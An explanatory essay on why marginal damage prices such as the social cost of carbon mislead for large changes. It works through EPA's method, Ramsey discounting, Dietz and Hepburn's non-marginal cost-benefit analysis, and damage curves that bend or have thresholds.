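# Why marginal damage pricing fails for large and catastrophic changes, from carbon to AI

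## How a marginal damage price is calculated

A marginal damage price is the money value of the harm done by one small extra unit of an activity, with everything else unchanged. Economists use these prices to compare harms that no market charges for, especially pollution, with ordinary costs and benefits. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon, which prices the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in a given year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives a central value of $190, in 2020 dollars, for a tonne emitted in 2020. The harm includes lost crops, damage to health, flooded property and disrupted energy supplies. Anything the modellers cannot estimate counts as zero, which is one reason the agency thinks its figure is probably too low.

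Nobody can observe the harm from a single tonne of carbon dioxide. Conventional air pollutants disappear within hours or days once the source stops, and many of their effects show up within a few years. *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a substantial fraction of carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and that its effects emerge over decades to millennia. The harm from one tonne is therefore a long stream of tiny losses, mixed in with the losses from every other tonne. Analysts calculate it by comparing two simulated futures that differ only in whether that tonne is emitted.

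### Two runs of the same model

The procedure goes like this:

1. The analysts project a baseline path, the assumed future course of consumption, population and emissions. EPA's path runs to 2300. It comes from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, which combined statistical models with expert judgement. A climate model turns the emissions into temperatures, and a damage model turns the temperatures into yearly losses, measured by what the people affected would pay to avoid them.
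2. They add a pulse, a small extra quantity of carbon dioxide in one year, and leave the rest of the path alone.
3. They run the climate and damage models again.
4. They subtract the first stream of yearly damages from the second.
5. They discount the differences back to the year of the pulse and add them up.
6. They divide the total by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pulse of one million tonnes in 2030 raises damage in 2080 from $4 trillion in the first run to $4 trillion plus $5 million in the second. Only the $5 million difference is used in the next step. If the discounted differences for all years sum to $230 million, the price is $230 a tonne, which matches EPA's actual central value for 2030.

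The $4 trillion cancels out, so the price per tonne measures only how steeply damage rises with emissions at one point on one path. The price can therefore be fairly modest even when total damage is enormous.

The pulse can be larger than one tonne without changing the price per tonne, as long as damage grows in proportion to the pulse. When EPA compared the responses of several climate models, it used a pulse of one gigatonne of carbon, or about 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly a tenth of what the world emits in a year.

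Every step is uncertain, so EPA repeats the calculation many times with random draws for growth, climate response and damages. It does this for each combination of three damage models and three discounting schemes, which gives nine distributions of possible prices. All nine have long right tails, meaning that a few draws give very high damages. EPA then averages across the damage models and publishes one price for each discounting scheme.

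### Why later harm counts for less

Discounting moves the answer a great deal, and two separate ideas lie behind it. The first is the utility discount rate, δ, the rate at which future wellbeing gets less weight only because it is later. The second is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they usually represent it with the isoelastic utility function:

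u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here c is consumption per person, u is the wellbeing it produces, and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. At η = 1 the formula is undefined, and the logarithm of c replaces it. The value of an extra dollar is the slope of this function, u′(c) = c^(−η). If η is zero, an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. At EPA's central value of 1.24, doubling consumption reduces that value to about 42 percent of what it was.

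The discounting rule follows in a couple of lines. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then after t years it is c₀e^(gt). One dollar of harm at that date is worth, in today's dollars,

e^(−δt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c₀) = e^(−δt) × (c_t/c₀)^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

So future goods lose value at the rate ρ = δ + ηg. This ρ is the consumption discount rate, and economists call the rule the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey's work of 1928. (EPA uses the same formula with different letters: its ρ is the δ here.)

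With EPA's central parameters, δ = 0.2 percent and η = 1.24, if consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year, then ρ = 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.5 = 2.06 percent, and $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $13 today. If growth is only 0.5 percent, ρ falls to 0.82 percent and the same damage is worth about $44. If consumption shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, ρ turns negative, and the $100 is worth about $152.

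The harm was $100 in all three cases, but g differed, and the analyst takes g from the baseline path. Anyone who discounts at 2 percent because people will be richer has already assumed that they will be, whatever the damage model predicts. EPA does subtract the baseline's own climate damage before it calculates growth, and it computes a separate discount rate for each simulated future, so a dollar lost in a poor future counts for more than a dollar lost in a rich one. Some of its simulations have negative discount rates, mostly because the economic projections include shrinking economies, and in a few cases only because climate damage makes growth negative.

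With MD_t for the extra damage in year t from one extra tonne, and E for the average over all the simulated futures, the whole calculation fits on one line:

social cost of carbon = E[ ∫ e^(−δt) u′(c_t) MD_t dt ] / u′(c₀)

The c_t in that expression is consumption on the baseline path. The pulse barely changes consumption, so the same weights can be used for both runs.

Economists have long disagreed about how to choose δ and η. Some argue that any δ above zero discriminates against people for being born later. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed specialists in discounting, zero was the most common answer for δ, although the median was 0.5 percent. EPA mostly avoids the ethical question by choosing δ and η so that the resulting rates match interest rates in financial markets, which it does for three starting rates.

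| Discount rate in the first decade | δ | η | Price of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Price of a tonne emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 | $380 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $190 | $230 |
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 | $140 |

Lowering the starting rate from 2.5 to 1.5 percent nearly triples the price. The parameter η also sets how much people are assumed to dislike risk, and some researchers think it would have to be between 2 and 10 to match the evidence on how people treat risk. EPA concedes that its lower values probably undervalue reducing climate risk, which matters more if the worst outcomes are the main worry.

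### What the price is for

The classic use of a marginal damage price is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which taxes each unit of a harmful activity at its marginal damage to others. If a government taxes carbon dioxide at $230 a tonne, a cement maker that can avoid emitting a tonne for $60 will do so, while one whose cheapest option costs $500 will keep emitting and pay the tax. Emissions fall wherever cutting them costs less than the harm they do, without either firm needing to know anything about the climate.

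The other use is cost-benefit analysis, where a regulator multiplies the price by the tonnes of emissions a rule prevents. A rule that prevents one million tonnes in 2030 has a climate benefit of $230 million in that year, or about $204 million when discounted to 2024 at 2 percent a year. For a rule that runs over many years, the regulator does this for each year, using that year's tonnes and price, and adds the results. *The social cost of carbon*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends the same treatment for public projects, with added emissions counted as a cost and removed emissions as a benefit.

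In 2008 a US federal appeals court ruled that the highway safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it set fuel economy standards without putting a money value on the avoided emissions. After the ruling, agencies began to use their own estimates, and in 2009 the government formed a working group to settle on common ones.

That arrangement has ended. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told federal agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions and expected the exceptions to be "few to none", and EPA left climate damage out of its sums when it repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. Other governments had taken the figure up by 2023: Canada recommended EPA's new values to its federal departments, Israel had adopted the earlier American ones and Germany had calculated its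 own. American states still show some interest too, since the energy plan that Virginia's governor put out in 2026 refers to the social cost of carbon, according to Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

### Three assumptions behind price times quantity

Multiplying a price by a number of tonnes is valid only if the change is small, the units are interchangeable and the baseline path does not change. Most regulations more or less meet these conditions.

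Smallness matters because the price is a slope. OECD's chapter has a stripped-down version of the theory that makes this easy to see. If the stock of carbon dioxide in the air holds steady at some level S*, then

social cost of carbon = D′(S*) / (ρ + φ)

where D′(S*) is the extra yearly damage from one more tonne at that level and φ is the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air. If one more tonne does $5 of harm a year, with ρ at 2 percent and φ at 0.5 percent, the price is $200. Multiplying $200 by a million tonnes means extending a straight line from S* and trusting the real damage curve to stay close to it. Over a million tonnes it almost certainly does. Over a few hundred billion it may not, since the curve can bend or jump.

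EPA left climate damage out of the vehicle repeal, arguing that the resulting change in global temperature would be tiny next to the uncertainty in the estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* replies that small temperature changes from many policies can add up to a large one, so analysts should count each of them along with its uncertainty. This seems right, because a marginal price exists so that officials can value changes too slight for anyone to notice. Marginal pricing becomes unreliable when the total change is so large that damage is no longer proportional to it.

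Carbon dioxide meets the condition of interchangeable units unusually well. It mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a truck in Ohio. The harm from street-level exhaust fumes, by contrast, depends on who is breathing nearby. Even among greenhouse gases, units are interchangeable only once analysts sort emissions by gas and year, so that two tonnes in the same class have nearly the same effect. A tonne of carbon dioxide costs $190 if emitted in 2020 and $310 if emitted in 2050. Methane has its own price, $1,600 a tonne for 2020 at EPA's central rate. It also helps to form ozone, which damages lungs, and EPA estimates that this harm adds about $320 a tonne to the climate price for the US population alone.

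The last assumption, that the path stays fixed, is the easiest to overlook. The regulator calculates the price for one particular future, and multiplying by that price is valid only if the decision under review doesn't change that future. Even a textbook carbon tax can break this assumption. In theory, the right Pigouvian tax is the price on the optimal path, where the benefit of emitting one more tonne equals the harm. But the OECD notes that many estimates start from a business-as-usual path instead. A tax set at the business-as-usual price will, if it works, move the world off that path, and the price will no longer match the future that follows. Owners of fossil fuels may also react to the tax. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn showed that a carbon tax that rises at a constant rate can lead them to extract faster now, before the higher rates arrive. EPA partly addresses the problem by including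 likely future climate policies in its projections, but it still treats any single decision as too small to affect the path.

Using the weights u′(c_t) from the baseline is reasonable for a single regulation. Preventing a million tonnes of emissions will not noticeably change how much people consume in 2100, so the weights remain good enough. They no longer are when a project or disaster is large enough to change how rich those people are. The economists Simon Dietz and Cameron Hepburn studied this case.

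## Dietz and Hepburn's case against marginal analysis of large projects

In 1972 the economists Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen published a manual on project evaluation for the United Nations. Its basic rule, which governments still use, is to discount a project's yearly net benefits, add them up, and go ahead if the total is positive. The economists admitted that they had assumed the project was small relative to the whole economy's consumption. They wrote that one would like to know what rule should replace the ordinary one for a large project, and whether an evaluator who kept using the ordinary rule would make "serious errors". They tried only one quick calculation, with a single utility function and a one-off benefit.

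In the four decades after the 1972 manual, economists studied how large projects shift relative prices, for instance by bidding up the price of cement, but few looked at projects that change how rich everyone is. Simon Dietz of the London School of Economics and Cameron Hepburn of Oxford took up the question in *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis* (2010) and treated it more fully in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (2013). The manual had mentioned the Aswan dam in Egypt as a possible case. The newer candidates were big dams or flood defences in small economies, and proposals to spend several percent of world output on low-carbon energy to move the world off its current path.

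### When the ordinary rule is safe

Write c_t for consumption per person in year t without the project, and Δ_t for the project's net benefit per person in that year, which is negative while costs exceed benefits. Dietz and Hepburn call a project non-marginal if it is too large for this approximation to hold:

u(c_t + Δ_t) ≈ u(c_t) + u′(c_t)Δ_t

The right-hand side is the first-order Taylor approximation, a straight line that touches the utility curve at c_t. The approximation is good close to c_t but gets worse further away if the curve bends, so a project's size matters only relative to consumption. A dam that would barely show in France's national accounts can be non-marginal in Laos.

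Their Proposition 1 sets out when the ordinary rule is reliable. If the approximation is exact, then

Σ Δ_t (1 + ρ_t)^(−t) > 0 exactly when Σ [u(c_t + Δ_t) − u(c_t)] (1 + δ_t)^(−t) > 0

The left-hand side is the ordinary test. The right-hand side is the condition that the test is supposed to detect, which is that the discounted sum of wellbeing goes up.

The proof is short. The Ramsey formula, written in yearly steps, makes the discount factor (1 + ρ_t)^(−t) equal to (1 + δ_t)^(−t) × u′(c_t)/u′(c_0). After that substitution, each term on the left is u′(c_t)Δ_t(1 + δ_t)^(−t) divided by u′(c_0). By assumption u′(c_t)Δ_t is exactly the change in utility. So the left-hand sum is the right-hand sum divided by u′(c_0), and since u′(c_0) is positive, the two have the same sign. (The 2010 version proved this in one direction only, from a positive discounted sum to a rise in welfare.)

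If the approximation isn't exact, there is an error term, the gap between the curve and the line. For the isoelastic utility function its leading part is

−(η/2) × c_t^(−η−1) × Δ_t²

Dividing this by the straight-line term u′(c_t)Δ_t gives the rule of thumb that the marginal method overvalues a moderate gain by a fraction of roughly (η/2) × (Δ_t/c_t). This fraction is zero if η is zero, and it doubles if the project doubles in size relative to the economy.

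Dietz and Hepburn give an example with logarithmic utility (η = 1), in which a project raises consumption by 10 percent once. The marginal method values the gain at 0.100, while the true gain in utility is log(1.1), or 0.0953. The project is therefore overvalued by about 5 percent, enough to make a slightly harmful project look worthwhile. Few projects raise a country's consumption by a tenth in one year, but Dietz and Hepburn reply that even errors of a percentage point or two might become significant when repeated over decades. The errors do add up in dollars, but the percentage error doesn't grow, because if every year's benefit is 2 percent too high, so is the total. Small errors like these change a decision only when large costs nearly cancel large benefits.

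### The same arithmetic for losses

Dietz and Hepburn (2013) calculate the numbers only for a gain. The table below applies the same utility function to losses and is not from their paper. One unit in the table is the value the marginal method gives to a person's entire consumption.

| Share of consumption lost | Marginal method | True loss, η = 0.5 | True loss, η = 1 | True loss, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
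| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.37 | 2.30 | 9.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.80 | 4.61 | 99.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | no limit | no limit |

At a 10 percent loss, the choice of method hardly matters. At a 99 percent loss with log utility, the marginal method gives a harm of 0.99 when the true value is 4.61, so it misses almost four fifths of the harm. It also understates how much worse one disaster is than another. It makes a 99 percent loss look only a tenth worse than a 90 percent loss, but with log utility it is twice as bad, because people are left with a hundredth of their old consumption instead of a tenth.

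An obvious repair is to keep the straight line and add correction terms. With log utility, if x is the share of consumption lost, the true loss is

−log(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + x⁴/4 + …

The marginal method keeps only the first term of the series. For a 50 percent loss, five terms give 0.689, close to the true value of 0.693. For a 99 percent loss, five terms give 2.23, less than half the true value, and it takes about 200 terms to get within 1 percent. At 100 percent the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so adding more terms never converges to a finite price for total loss.

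That conclusion depends on η. If η is below 1, the series converges, and at η = 0.5 losing everything is twice as bad as the marginal figure implies. But governments mostly use values of 1 or higher. EPA's three range from 1.02 to 1.42. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British departments follow when they appraise public spending, uses 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom's (2026) *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, puts the plausible range at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25.

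### Which path should set the discount rate?

A large climate project comes with three consumption paths from which an analyst could take the discount rate. Dietz and Hepburn define them as follows:

- **Business as usual:** emissions continue, and climate damage reduces consumption.
- **With the project:** consumption is lower at first, because cutting emissions costs money and the climate responds slowly, and higher later.
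- **The "utopian" path:** past growth continues, with neither climate damage nor the cost of preventing it.

Many earlier studies took their discount rates from the utopian path, although nobody expects it to happen. People in the future are richest on this path, so it tends to give the highest discount rates and the lowest value for future benefits.

For a small project, business as usual and the with-project path are nearly the same, so the analyst can use either. For a large one, the choice of path can determine whether the project is approved. In a simple example that isn't in the paper, someone with log utility consumes 100 in each of two periods and gives wellbeing in both equal weight. A project costs 30 in the first period and pays something back in the second. On the path without the project, a unit of consumption is worth the same in both periods, so the project passes the ordinary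 test if the payoff is above 30. On the path with the project, the person is poorer in the first period than in the second, so a unit is worth more in the first, and the payoff must be above 75 to pass the same test. Wellbeing rises if the payoff is above about 43. An analyst who used the first path would therefore approve a harmful project with a payoff of 40, and one who used the second would reject a good project with a payoff of 60.

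This isn't a quirk of the numbers. For any utility curve that bends downwards,

u′(c + Δ)Δ ≤ u(c + Δ) − u(c) ≤ u′(c)Δ

so a test that takes its weights from the path without the project always flatters the project, and a test that takes them from the path with it is always too harsh. It follows that when the two tests agree, their shared verdict is right. An analyst who has only ordinary discounting tools can therefore run both, and needs a full welfare calculation only if they disagree. The utopian path comes with no such guarantee, since it may lie outside the other two.

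Dietz and Hepburn propose skipping the weights. The analyst adds up discounted wellbeing on the path with the project and subtracts the equivalent total for business as usual. To convert the difference into money, the analyst finds the one-off increase in consumption today that would raise welfare by the same amount. Dietz and Hepburn call that increase the project's true net present value.

### A surprising effect of population growth

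In a growing economy, a higher η normally lowers an investment's value, because those who pay are poorer than those who benefit. Proposition 2 shows that, in a two-period model, raising η from zero can instead increase a large project's value, but only if two conditions hold. Population must grow faster than the utility discount rate, so that the larger future generation carries more weight than the present one. The benefit per person must also exceed a threshold, which rises with consumption growth and the project's cost.

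In an example with invented numbers, people consume 100 each in both periods, the population doubles, and wellbeing isn't discounted. A project costs each present person 10 and gives each future person 100. If η is zero, the project is worth −10 + 2 × 100 = 190 per present person. If η is 1, a gift to present people would have to be 260 each to do as much good as the project. The gift is larger because diminishing marginal utility now applies to its imaginary recipients too. Each extra unit they receive does them less good, so it takes more to match the welfare that the project creates.

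Dietz and Hepburn explain the result in much the same way, and add that a high enough η lowers the value again. They consider the conditions fairly ordinary for a poor country with a fast-growing population. The result matters here mainly because it comes from converting welfare into a present gift, a step that also affects the climate results.

### The climate test

To see how large the errors get in practice, Dietz and Hepburn used William Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known of the integrated assessment models that link the economy to the climate. In DICE, capital and labour produce a single good, production emits carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide warms the planet, and a damage function converts the warming into lost output. The model is deterministic and has one representative consumer for the whole world.

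Dietz and Hepburn examined a project to hold carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 420 parts per million, one and a half times its preindustrial level, from 2005 to 2205. The concentration has since passed that level, and even in 2013 they called the aim "possibly unrealistic". The project suited a test of non-marginal effects because it was one of the most aggressive proposals under discussion, with high costs and potentially high benefits. They compared its true value with the ordinary discounted sum on each of the three paths, for many values of η.

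With a utility discount rate of 1 percent, the main results were these:

| η | Ordinary discounted sum compared with the true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | No difference on any path |
| 0.5 | Right sign, but about $25 trillion too low, roughly 30 percent of the true value |
| 1 | Small error in dollars, but the wrong sign on two of the three paths |
| Above 1.5 | Still too low, but correctly negative |

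At η = 1 the project improves welfare. An analyst using the business-as-usual path would have accepted it, but one using the with-project path or the utopian path would have rejected it. This is fairly damaging to the ordinary method, because Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics used η = 1 and the UK guidance uses it too. But the project's true net benefit at that value is close to zero. Dietz and Hepburn warn that such models' estimates are uncertain, and that very small net benefits deserve limited confidence however one calculates them. A slightly different damage function could move the point at which the project stops being worthwhile by more than the ordinary method's error.

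When they set the utility discount rate to zero, the gap became much larger. The true value rose steeply as η went from 0 to 1, while all three ordinary sums fell steeply. Population growth caused this, as in Proposition 2. The gap was small again once η reached about 1.5.

In DICE, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C. Dietz and Hepburn also tried 6°C, with the utility discount rate back at 1 percent. The true value again rose with η at first, but this time population growth did not contribute. Severe climate damage makes some later generations so poor that helping them reduces inequality over time, and η measures how much a society dislikes inequality. They found similarly large errors when they replaced Nordhaus's damage function with a more pessimistic one by Martin Weitzman.

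### Is the $25 trillion error real?

Oddly, the marginal method overvalued a gain in the 10 percent example but undervalued the project in the DICE runs. The DICE estimate was too low even on the business-as-usual path, which should overstate the project's value.

The gift is almost certainly the explanation. For the earlier project that costs 10 and pays 100 to twice as many people, with η at 1, the ordinary sum on the path without the project is 190. The true value is 260, so the ordinary method seems to undervalue the project. But converting the same gain in wellbeing at the value of the first extra unit consumed today gives only 128, and by that standard the ordinary method overvalues the project. Both conversions describe the same change in welfare. The gift gives the larger money figure because the last units of an enormous gift do very little good, so it takes many of them to match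 the gain in wellbeing.

At η = 0.5, the climate project's true value was about $83 trillion, more than the world's annual output. Suppose the world consumes $50 trillion in the year of the gift (a round number, not the paper's figure). Converting the welfare gain to dollars at the value of the first extra dollar would then give about $63 trillion, which would remove $20 trillion of the $25 trillion error. This calculation is rough, and the exact split depends on how the paper set up its first period, but it suggests that most of the headline error comes from expressing a huge welfare gain as a lump sum today. The same step probably accounts for even more of the enormous errors at a zero utility discount rate.

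Marginal analysis still fails for large projects, because the same benefit can be worth $83 trillion or $63 trillion depending on how welfare is converted into dollars, which never happens with a small project. But the paper's findings that marginal analysis gets a project's sign wrong deserve more weight than its findings about the size of the dollar errors. Whichever conversion is used, the present gift equivalent to a project is positive exactly when the project raises welfare.

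Dietz and Hepburn also raise the question, in their introduction, of whether the shift from marginal to non-marginal analysis matters as much as the well-known disputes over discounting. Tol (2003) had earlier surveyed estimates in *The marginal costs of carbon dioxide emissions* and found that the 90th percentile rose from $27 per tonne of carbon in studies with a utility discount rate of 3 percent to $1,478 in studies with a rate of zero or less. An error of 30 percent is modest next to that fifty-fold difference. For the sort of climate damage that DICE projects, the choice of utility discount rate usually matters more than the choice between marginal and non-marginal analysis.

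### A dam in Laos

The other test was the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam, which Laos built between 2005 and 2010 with World Bank loans and guarantees. By the World Bank's figures, the net benefits ranged from about minus $240 million during construction to plus $250 million in operation. Total consumption in Laos was only about $2.5 billion, so construction cost roughly a tenth of it. Dietz and Hepburn projected what would have happened without the dam by extending the country's average growth in output and population from 1984 to 2008, then added the dam's costs and benefits.

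For η up to 1.5, the marginal estimates were well below the true value but had the right sign. For η between 3 and 3.75, the estimate from one of the two paths always had the wrong sign. As η rises through that range, the dam's estimated value becomes negative too early on the path with the project and too late on the path without it, as the inequality for bending curves predicts. The population of Laos was growing fast enough to meet the first condition of Proposition 2, but the dam was too small to meet the second, so its value kept falling as η rose.

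How much this matters depends on whether anyone should use an η above 3. Dietz and Hepburn cite Weitzman and Dasgupta, who argued for values between 2 and 4 after the Stern review. But the highest value EPA uses is 1.42, and Freeman and Groom go no higher than 1.5. At values this low, the ordinary method would have misjudged the size of the dam's benefit but still supported building the dam.

The calculation also subtracts the construction costs from Laotian consumption in the years when the builders spent the money. Foreign loans can prevent this by letting a country spread the cost over the years when the dam earns an income. To the extent that they did so here, consumption fell by less than a tenth, and the dam was closer to marginal than the paper assumes. Other omissions could make the dam look more marginal than it was. The World Bank's figures leave out any effect on long-run growth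 and, as Dietz and Hepburn noted in 2010, environmental damage and the cost to displaced communities.

### Who was making the mistake

To show that the mistake was common in climate economics, Dietz and Hepburn turned to published estimates of the cost of emissions. *The marginal damage costs of carbon dioxide emissions* (Tol, 2005) had collected 103 estimates from 28 studies, with a median of $14 and a mean of $93 per tonne of carbon. Dietz and Hepburn counted 62 that used a discount rate fixed in advance, so climate damage could not affect the growth rate used to set it. In 2010, a US government working group also fixed the rate in advance, although it had models that could calculate it.

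The count is useful, but it combines two separate problems. Tol's estimates were for one extra tonne, which is a marginal change, but those 62 estimates valued it on a path that ignored climate damage. That can be fixed while keeping a marginal price, as EPA did in 2023 when it subtracted the baseline's climate damage before computing its discount rates. The other problem is using the price of one tonne to value a programme that remakes the energy system, which is an error however much the price is improved.

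Dietz and Hepburn see "little excuse" for using marginal methods to evaluate climate policy as a whole. Integrated assessment models already project consumption with and without a policy, so they can compute the whole change in welfare with no extra structure. Nordhaus and Stern had both done this full calculation. For a dam or a sea wall, the analyst needs a forecast of national consumption, which takes more work, though public data were enough for Laos.

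The UK may adopt the same remedy. The Treasury's 2025 review of its guidance reported complaints that it was bad at assessing "transformational change", and Freeman and Groom were asked, among other things, whether such projects needed a different discount rate. They recommended explicit welfare analysis for the largest, non-marginal projects. The research centre CETEx had advised against a special rate for transformational projects, and preferred a single, lower rate for everything the government does. A lower rate would raise the value of distant benefits, but its weights would still be based on one path. It can't correct for a project that changes the path, so the welfare calculation works better on this point.

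### Where the argument stops

Dietz and Hepburn conclude that the errors are small when η is extremely low or extremely high. They are right about low values, since the utility curve is a straight line when η is zero and Proposition 1 then holds for projects of any size. For high values, the conclusion is true only of the absolute error. For a 10 percent gain, the marginal method overstates the benefit by about 5 percent at η = 1, by 21 percent at η = 4 and by 56 percent at η = 10. The absolute error shrinks because the units of utility shrink, and the 2010 version adds the condition that consumption must be greater than 1, which depends on whether consumption is measured in dollars or in millions of dollars. In the DICE runs, the error probably shrinks instead because a very high η discounts the future so heavily that only the early costs, which are small, still count. A high η is no reassurance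 to an evaluator who worries about severe losses, as the last column of the table of losses shows.

The model leaves out changes in relative prices, though a project that takes a tenth of a country's consumption will surely change the prices of labour and concrete there. Where this matters, Dietz and Hepburn recommend a more detailed model of the economy, with separate sectors. They also leave out risk, which they call a worthwhile extension. Leaving it out probably makes their case look weaker than it is, because the linear approximation fails worst in futures where people lose most of what they have, and a model that runs a single middling future leaves those futures out. The paper also does not deal with several large projects at once, each of which changes the path an analyst would use to value the others.

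The paper also does not show how large a loss human extinction would be. The infinite loss in the bottom row of the table is for people who are still alive but have nothing to consume. In Dietz and Hepburn's model, the project changes how much each person has but not how many people there are. Extinction changes the number of people, so the loss is all the wellbeing those people would have had, which depends on the height of the utility curve and not on its slope.

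The standard utility formula does not give a meaningful absolute level of utility. Suppose each person consumes $20,000 a year and utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each person's utility is 9.9 if consumption is measured in dollars but −3.9 if it is measured in millions of dollars, so the choice of unit determines whether their disappearance counts as a loss or an improvement. When η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is above 1, the formula makes utility negative at every level of consumption, so taken literally it always counts extinction as an improvement. This does not affect the results for DICE or Laos, because a constant added to everyone's utility cancels out when the same people exist on both paths. To value extinction, the analyst has to choose that constant, which the theory of large projects does not supply, and so in effect decide how good a life must be to be worth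 living.

The argument takes the yearly net benefits Δ_t as known, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the utility function. If the damage function is also curved or has jumps, using a marginal price introduces an error in Δ_t itself, before utility is considered.

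## When damage curves bend or jump

Multiplying tonnes by a price can badly misstate a project's yearly benefits even when η is zero and utility causes no error, because the harm from one tonne may depend on how many other tonnes there are.

### Price times quantity and the area under the curve

Let D(Q) be the total damage done by Q units of pollution. Marginal damage is the slope D′(Q), and average damage is D(Q)/Q. If total damage is proportional to Q, marginal and average damage are equal at every Q, so a price set at marginal damage, multiplied by quantity, equals total damage exactly.

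Now suppose D(Q) = ½kQ², where k is a constant in dollars. Marginal damage is kQ, twice the average damage per unit. Cutting pollution from 100 units to 20 lowers total damage from 5,000k to 200k, so the cut is worth 4,800k. Pricing all 80 units at the initial marginal damage, 100k, gives 8,000k, which is two thirds too high. Pricing them at the final marginal damage, 20k, gives 1,600k, a third of the correct value.

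The right total comes from re-pricing along the way. Value the first unit removed at 100k, the next at 99k, and so on down to 21k for the last, and the sum is 4,840k. Smaller steps come closer, and in the limit the sum is the area under the marginal damage curve:

∫₂₀¹⁰⁰ kQ dQ = ½k(100² − 20²) = 4,800k

So marginal prices can value a large change, as long as the analyst has the whole run of them.

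Several links between a tonne of carbon dioxide and the harm it causes are curved, and in different directions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe them in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* for DICE-2023, an update of the model Dietz and Hepburn used. Land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions as the total grows. After a century, about 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remains in the air, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion. But the heat trapped rises only with the logarithm of the concentration, so each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less than the last. Damage then grows with the square of the warming, from 3.1 percent of world output at 3°C to 7.0 percent at 4.5°C.

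### Carbon prices that depend on the path

Stern's 2007 review put the social cost of carbon at about $85 a tonne if the world stayed on business as usual, but at $25 to $30 if it stabilised greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 450 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A programme that moves the world from the first path to the second therefore has no single price per tonne, since using $85 for every tonne would overstate the benefit and using $25 would understate it.

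Barrage and Nordhaus's more recent figures, in 2019 dollars, vary less:

| Path | Price of a tonne emitted in 2020 | Price of a tonne emitted in 2050 | Output lost to climate damage in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | $66 | $175 | 4.4% |
| Paris pledges, extended | $61 | $159 | 3.1% |
| Best balance of costs and benefits | $50 | $125 | 2.3% |
| Warming kept below 2°C | $75 | $213 | 1.4% |

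In the first three rows, the price falls as damage falls. It is about a quarter lower under the best balance than under current policies, and warming in 2100 is 2.6°C instead of 3.6°C. A quadratic damage curve implies roughly this drop in price, because marginal damage per degree is then proportional to temperature. The last row has the least damage but the highest price. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a strict limit acts like a damage curve with a sharp kink at 2°C, so the $75 includes the cost of staying under the limit as well as the harm from warming.

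*The social cost of carbon emissions* (Foley, Rezai and Taylor, 2013) reports a much larger gap. In its model, a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $55 of harm on the optimal path and about $410 on business as usual, where climate damage eventually destroys 30 percent of potential output. Part of this gap comes from the utility effect described in the previous section. Consumption per person settles at about $4,500 on business as usual, against $7,500 on the optimal path, so with the model's η of 2, a dollar lost on business as usual counts up to 2.8 times as much. That leaves a factor of at least 2.7 for the bend in the damage itself.

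On Foley and colleagues' business-as-usual path, a tonne of emissions does $410 of harm but would cost only about $44 to avoid. The two figures are equal only when society has already cut emissions to the efficient level. They conclude that a social cost of carbon means little unless its author states the emissions path it assumes.

The disagreement over how much the path matters is mostly about how steeply damages rise at high temperatures. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damage curve for warming of up to 4°C and warn that it is poorly suited to higher temperatures. They add damages of 1 percent of output at 3°C to account for tipping points, but spread them along the same smooth quadratic curve, so the price never jumps.

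Comparing prices across standard scenarios is a poor way to settle this, because the scenarios also differ in economic growth. Among the *shared socioeconomic pathways* (SSPs), the storylines climate researchers use for projections, SSP3 has slow growth and high emissions, while SSP5 has fast growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas. In *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026), Sweden's national carbon price is nearly twice as high under SSP3 as under SSP5, and the global price in *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) is also highest under SSP3. But *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (2023) finds its lowest price on an SSP3 path and attributes this to slow growth. Slow growth lowers the price by leaving a smaller economy to damage, but raises it by lowering the discount rate, and either effect can be larger. A cleaner method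 is to keep one model and change only the temperature target, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does with a modified version of DICE.

### A known threshold

Suppose a pollutant does no harm up to 100 units a year, but anything above that destroys a fishery worth $1 million. An extra unit does no damage at 90 units, and none at 110 because the fishery is already gone. The marginal damage price is therefore zero on both sides of the threshold, and a tax set at that price gives polluters no reason to stop at 100.

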